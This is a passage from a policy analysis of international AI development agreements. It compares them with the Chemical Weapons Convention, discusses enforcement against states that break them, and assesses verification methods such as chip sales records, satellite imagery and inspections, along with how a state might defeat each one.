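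The main difficulty is proving that the state was behind the violation. The commentary cites a tribunal that wanted "reasonable certainty" about who had acted and how they were connected to the state. A written rated order would provide that, but other governments may never see the order if officials classify it, and a Chinese intelligence officer may not write anything down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the American government and AI companies might become more closely intertwined. Rivals would then suspect the government of being behind every corporate violation, even if they couldn't prove it.

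### How the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids much of this difficulty by giving states duties concerning private industry. It forbids member states to make chemical weapons or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to make them. A government that ordered a private plant to produce nerve gas would break the convention by giving the order, whether or not the plant's conduct legally counted as the state's.

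Each member must also make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do. Governments declare private plants that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit many of them. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected state may protect unrelated secrets but may not refuse the inspection. No member appears to have requested one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

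An AI agreement could adopt the same approach. States would declare large data centers, criminalize banned training, accept inspections and promise not to order or encourage violations. If the agreement also held each state responsible for every banned run on its territory, other members would only have to prove that the run took place. That may seem harsh on a government deceived by a rogue company, so the agreement could reduce the penalty for a state that promptly reported and stopped the violation.

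Reporting duties could also test whether a government was complicit in a company's violation. If inspectors found a banned run that the authorities had known about for months and not reported, the government could hardly claim to be a victim. The test would be less useful if officials had avoided leaving a record of what they knew.

### Who would punish the state?

The International Law Commission's articles allow an injured state to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations. For example, it could withhold chips it had promised to deliver. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which an international agency reports violations and the UN Security Council can respond. The paper suggests that an AI regime could restrict trade with violators, revoke the digital licenses their chips need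 to keep running, or make chips shut down after a certain amount of computing.

One discouraging precedent is North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The UN Security Council would be even less able to stop the United States or China, since each can veto its decisions. Remotely deactivating AI chips could hurt a country that imports them, but a country that makes its own could leave out the deactivation mechanism.

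Penalties can also come too late. In April 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights over attacks its air force had carried out four years earlier. A training run may take only a few months, and the finished model can be copied, so a violator penalized years later would still have the model.

### Checking an agreement without the company's help

Research on verification has generally focused on states that cheat, and much less on companies that want to cooperate but are not allowed to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines verification as the ability of nations to detect violations, preferably before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on AI projects that involve states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight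 proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites, and five each include whistleblower protections and reports on how companies use their computing power. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or sovereignty.

A government that orders a company to violate an agreement can also order it to lie about the violation. The table groups the methods by whose help they need.

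| Method | Whose help it needs | How the state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The developer | Order false reports |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Individual employees | Threaten them with prison |
| Chip sales records | Chip makers and distributors | Use front companies or domestic chips |
| Satellite images | Nobody in the country | Use small or disguised sites |
| Electricity data | Usually the grid operator | Falsify records or generate power on site |
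| Inspections | The state | Refuse or delay entry |
| Monitoring devices on chips | Whoever controls the chips | Tamper with the devices |
| Foreign intelligence | Perhaps a secret source | Tighten security |

Sales records are valuable because many are held abroad. The US or Chinese government can order its own developers to stay silent, but it has much less power over a memory maker in South Korea or a lithography company in the Netherlands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that even classified programs will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Traceable purchases become less likely as China replaces foreign chips with its own, since the records will then be in China too.

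Existing records also have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, although it was looking just for large sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and a hidden project might need only 10,000.

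Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, but the site would use about as much electricity as a town. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days at a site near the limit of what satellites can detect. A state willing to wait that long would have a fair chance of hiding the run.

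Hiding will become easier if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would become intractable first, while tracking new chips and supervising known sites would remain feasible at lower compute thresholds. The best time to count existing chips is therefore when an agreement begins, before owners have much reason to hide them.

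Satellites and electricity data have a different weakness at known sites, where a data center looks the same from above whether it is serving a chatbot or carrying out a forbidden run. To tell the difference, inspectors need to take measurements from the chips or the cables between them, or rerun a sample of the work that the developer declared. Taking measurements requires equipment that the state has not tampered with. Rerunning work could expose a false declaration, but it would not reveal undeclared work unless inspectors also knew how much computing the site did in total.

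Physical access can make up for some immature technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors can count chips, watch them with sealed cameras and, if nothing else works, confirm that the power is off. They don't need the developer's goodwill to do this, but they do need the state to let them in. *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse because data centers or state-run AI research may be at sensitive sites. Other members could not tell whether a refusal concealed a banned run or a legal military project. An agreement would therefore work better if it treated refusal as a breach.

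Intelligence agencies can help where inspectors cannot go, but governments often hesitate to share their evidence for fear of exposing a source. Electricity data is easier to share because it is less sensitive. An agency that learned of a secret site from a spy could point inspectors to the site's power use instead.

Without company cooperation, other states could probably still find a very large new data center. They would be much less likely to detect a small site, or a banned run in a known data center that the state had closed to inspectors. Silencing the staff hinders detection most in these cases, because an engineer would know what the chips were doing.

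### The same powers can enforce an agreement

These powers can also help a state keep an AI agreement, because a government that wants to honor one needs to control its companies. Without such powers, a state might sincerely promise restraint and be unable to stop a developer from ignoring the promise. An American president could use section 705 to make developers report training runs and might use an allocation order to stop a run. China could ask about chips in its mobilization surveys, and it has already shown with Manus that it can undo a company's plans.

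The objection is right about companies that want to cheat. Suppose there is a 20% chance in a given year that a developer will want to do a banned run, and a 5% chance that its government will want it to. If the government can fully control the developer, only the 5% matters. So a strong state could make an agreement safer, especially while companies are more eager than governments to take risks.

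But the state can use this power for whatever policy it chooses. A law that lets officials halt a training run may also let them order one that violates the agreement, and the company has to obey either order. Other members can therefore rely on the state's control of its companies only as long as they trust its intentions, and an agreement needs verification because they cannot be sure of those.

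A company that can refuse also provides a second check. If the government wants to cheat and there is a 50% chance that the developer will refuse and a court will support it, the risk from the government falls from 5% to 2.5%. The same independence would increase the risk if it let the developer defy a lawful ban. An agreement could try to keep the benefit without the added risk by requiring each state to keep its power to stop banned training and give up its power to order it. Congress could write that into the DPA, and American judges might enforce it against a president. In China, the Party could reverse its decision, and the courts would probably not stop it.
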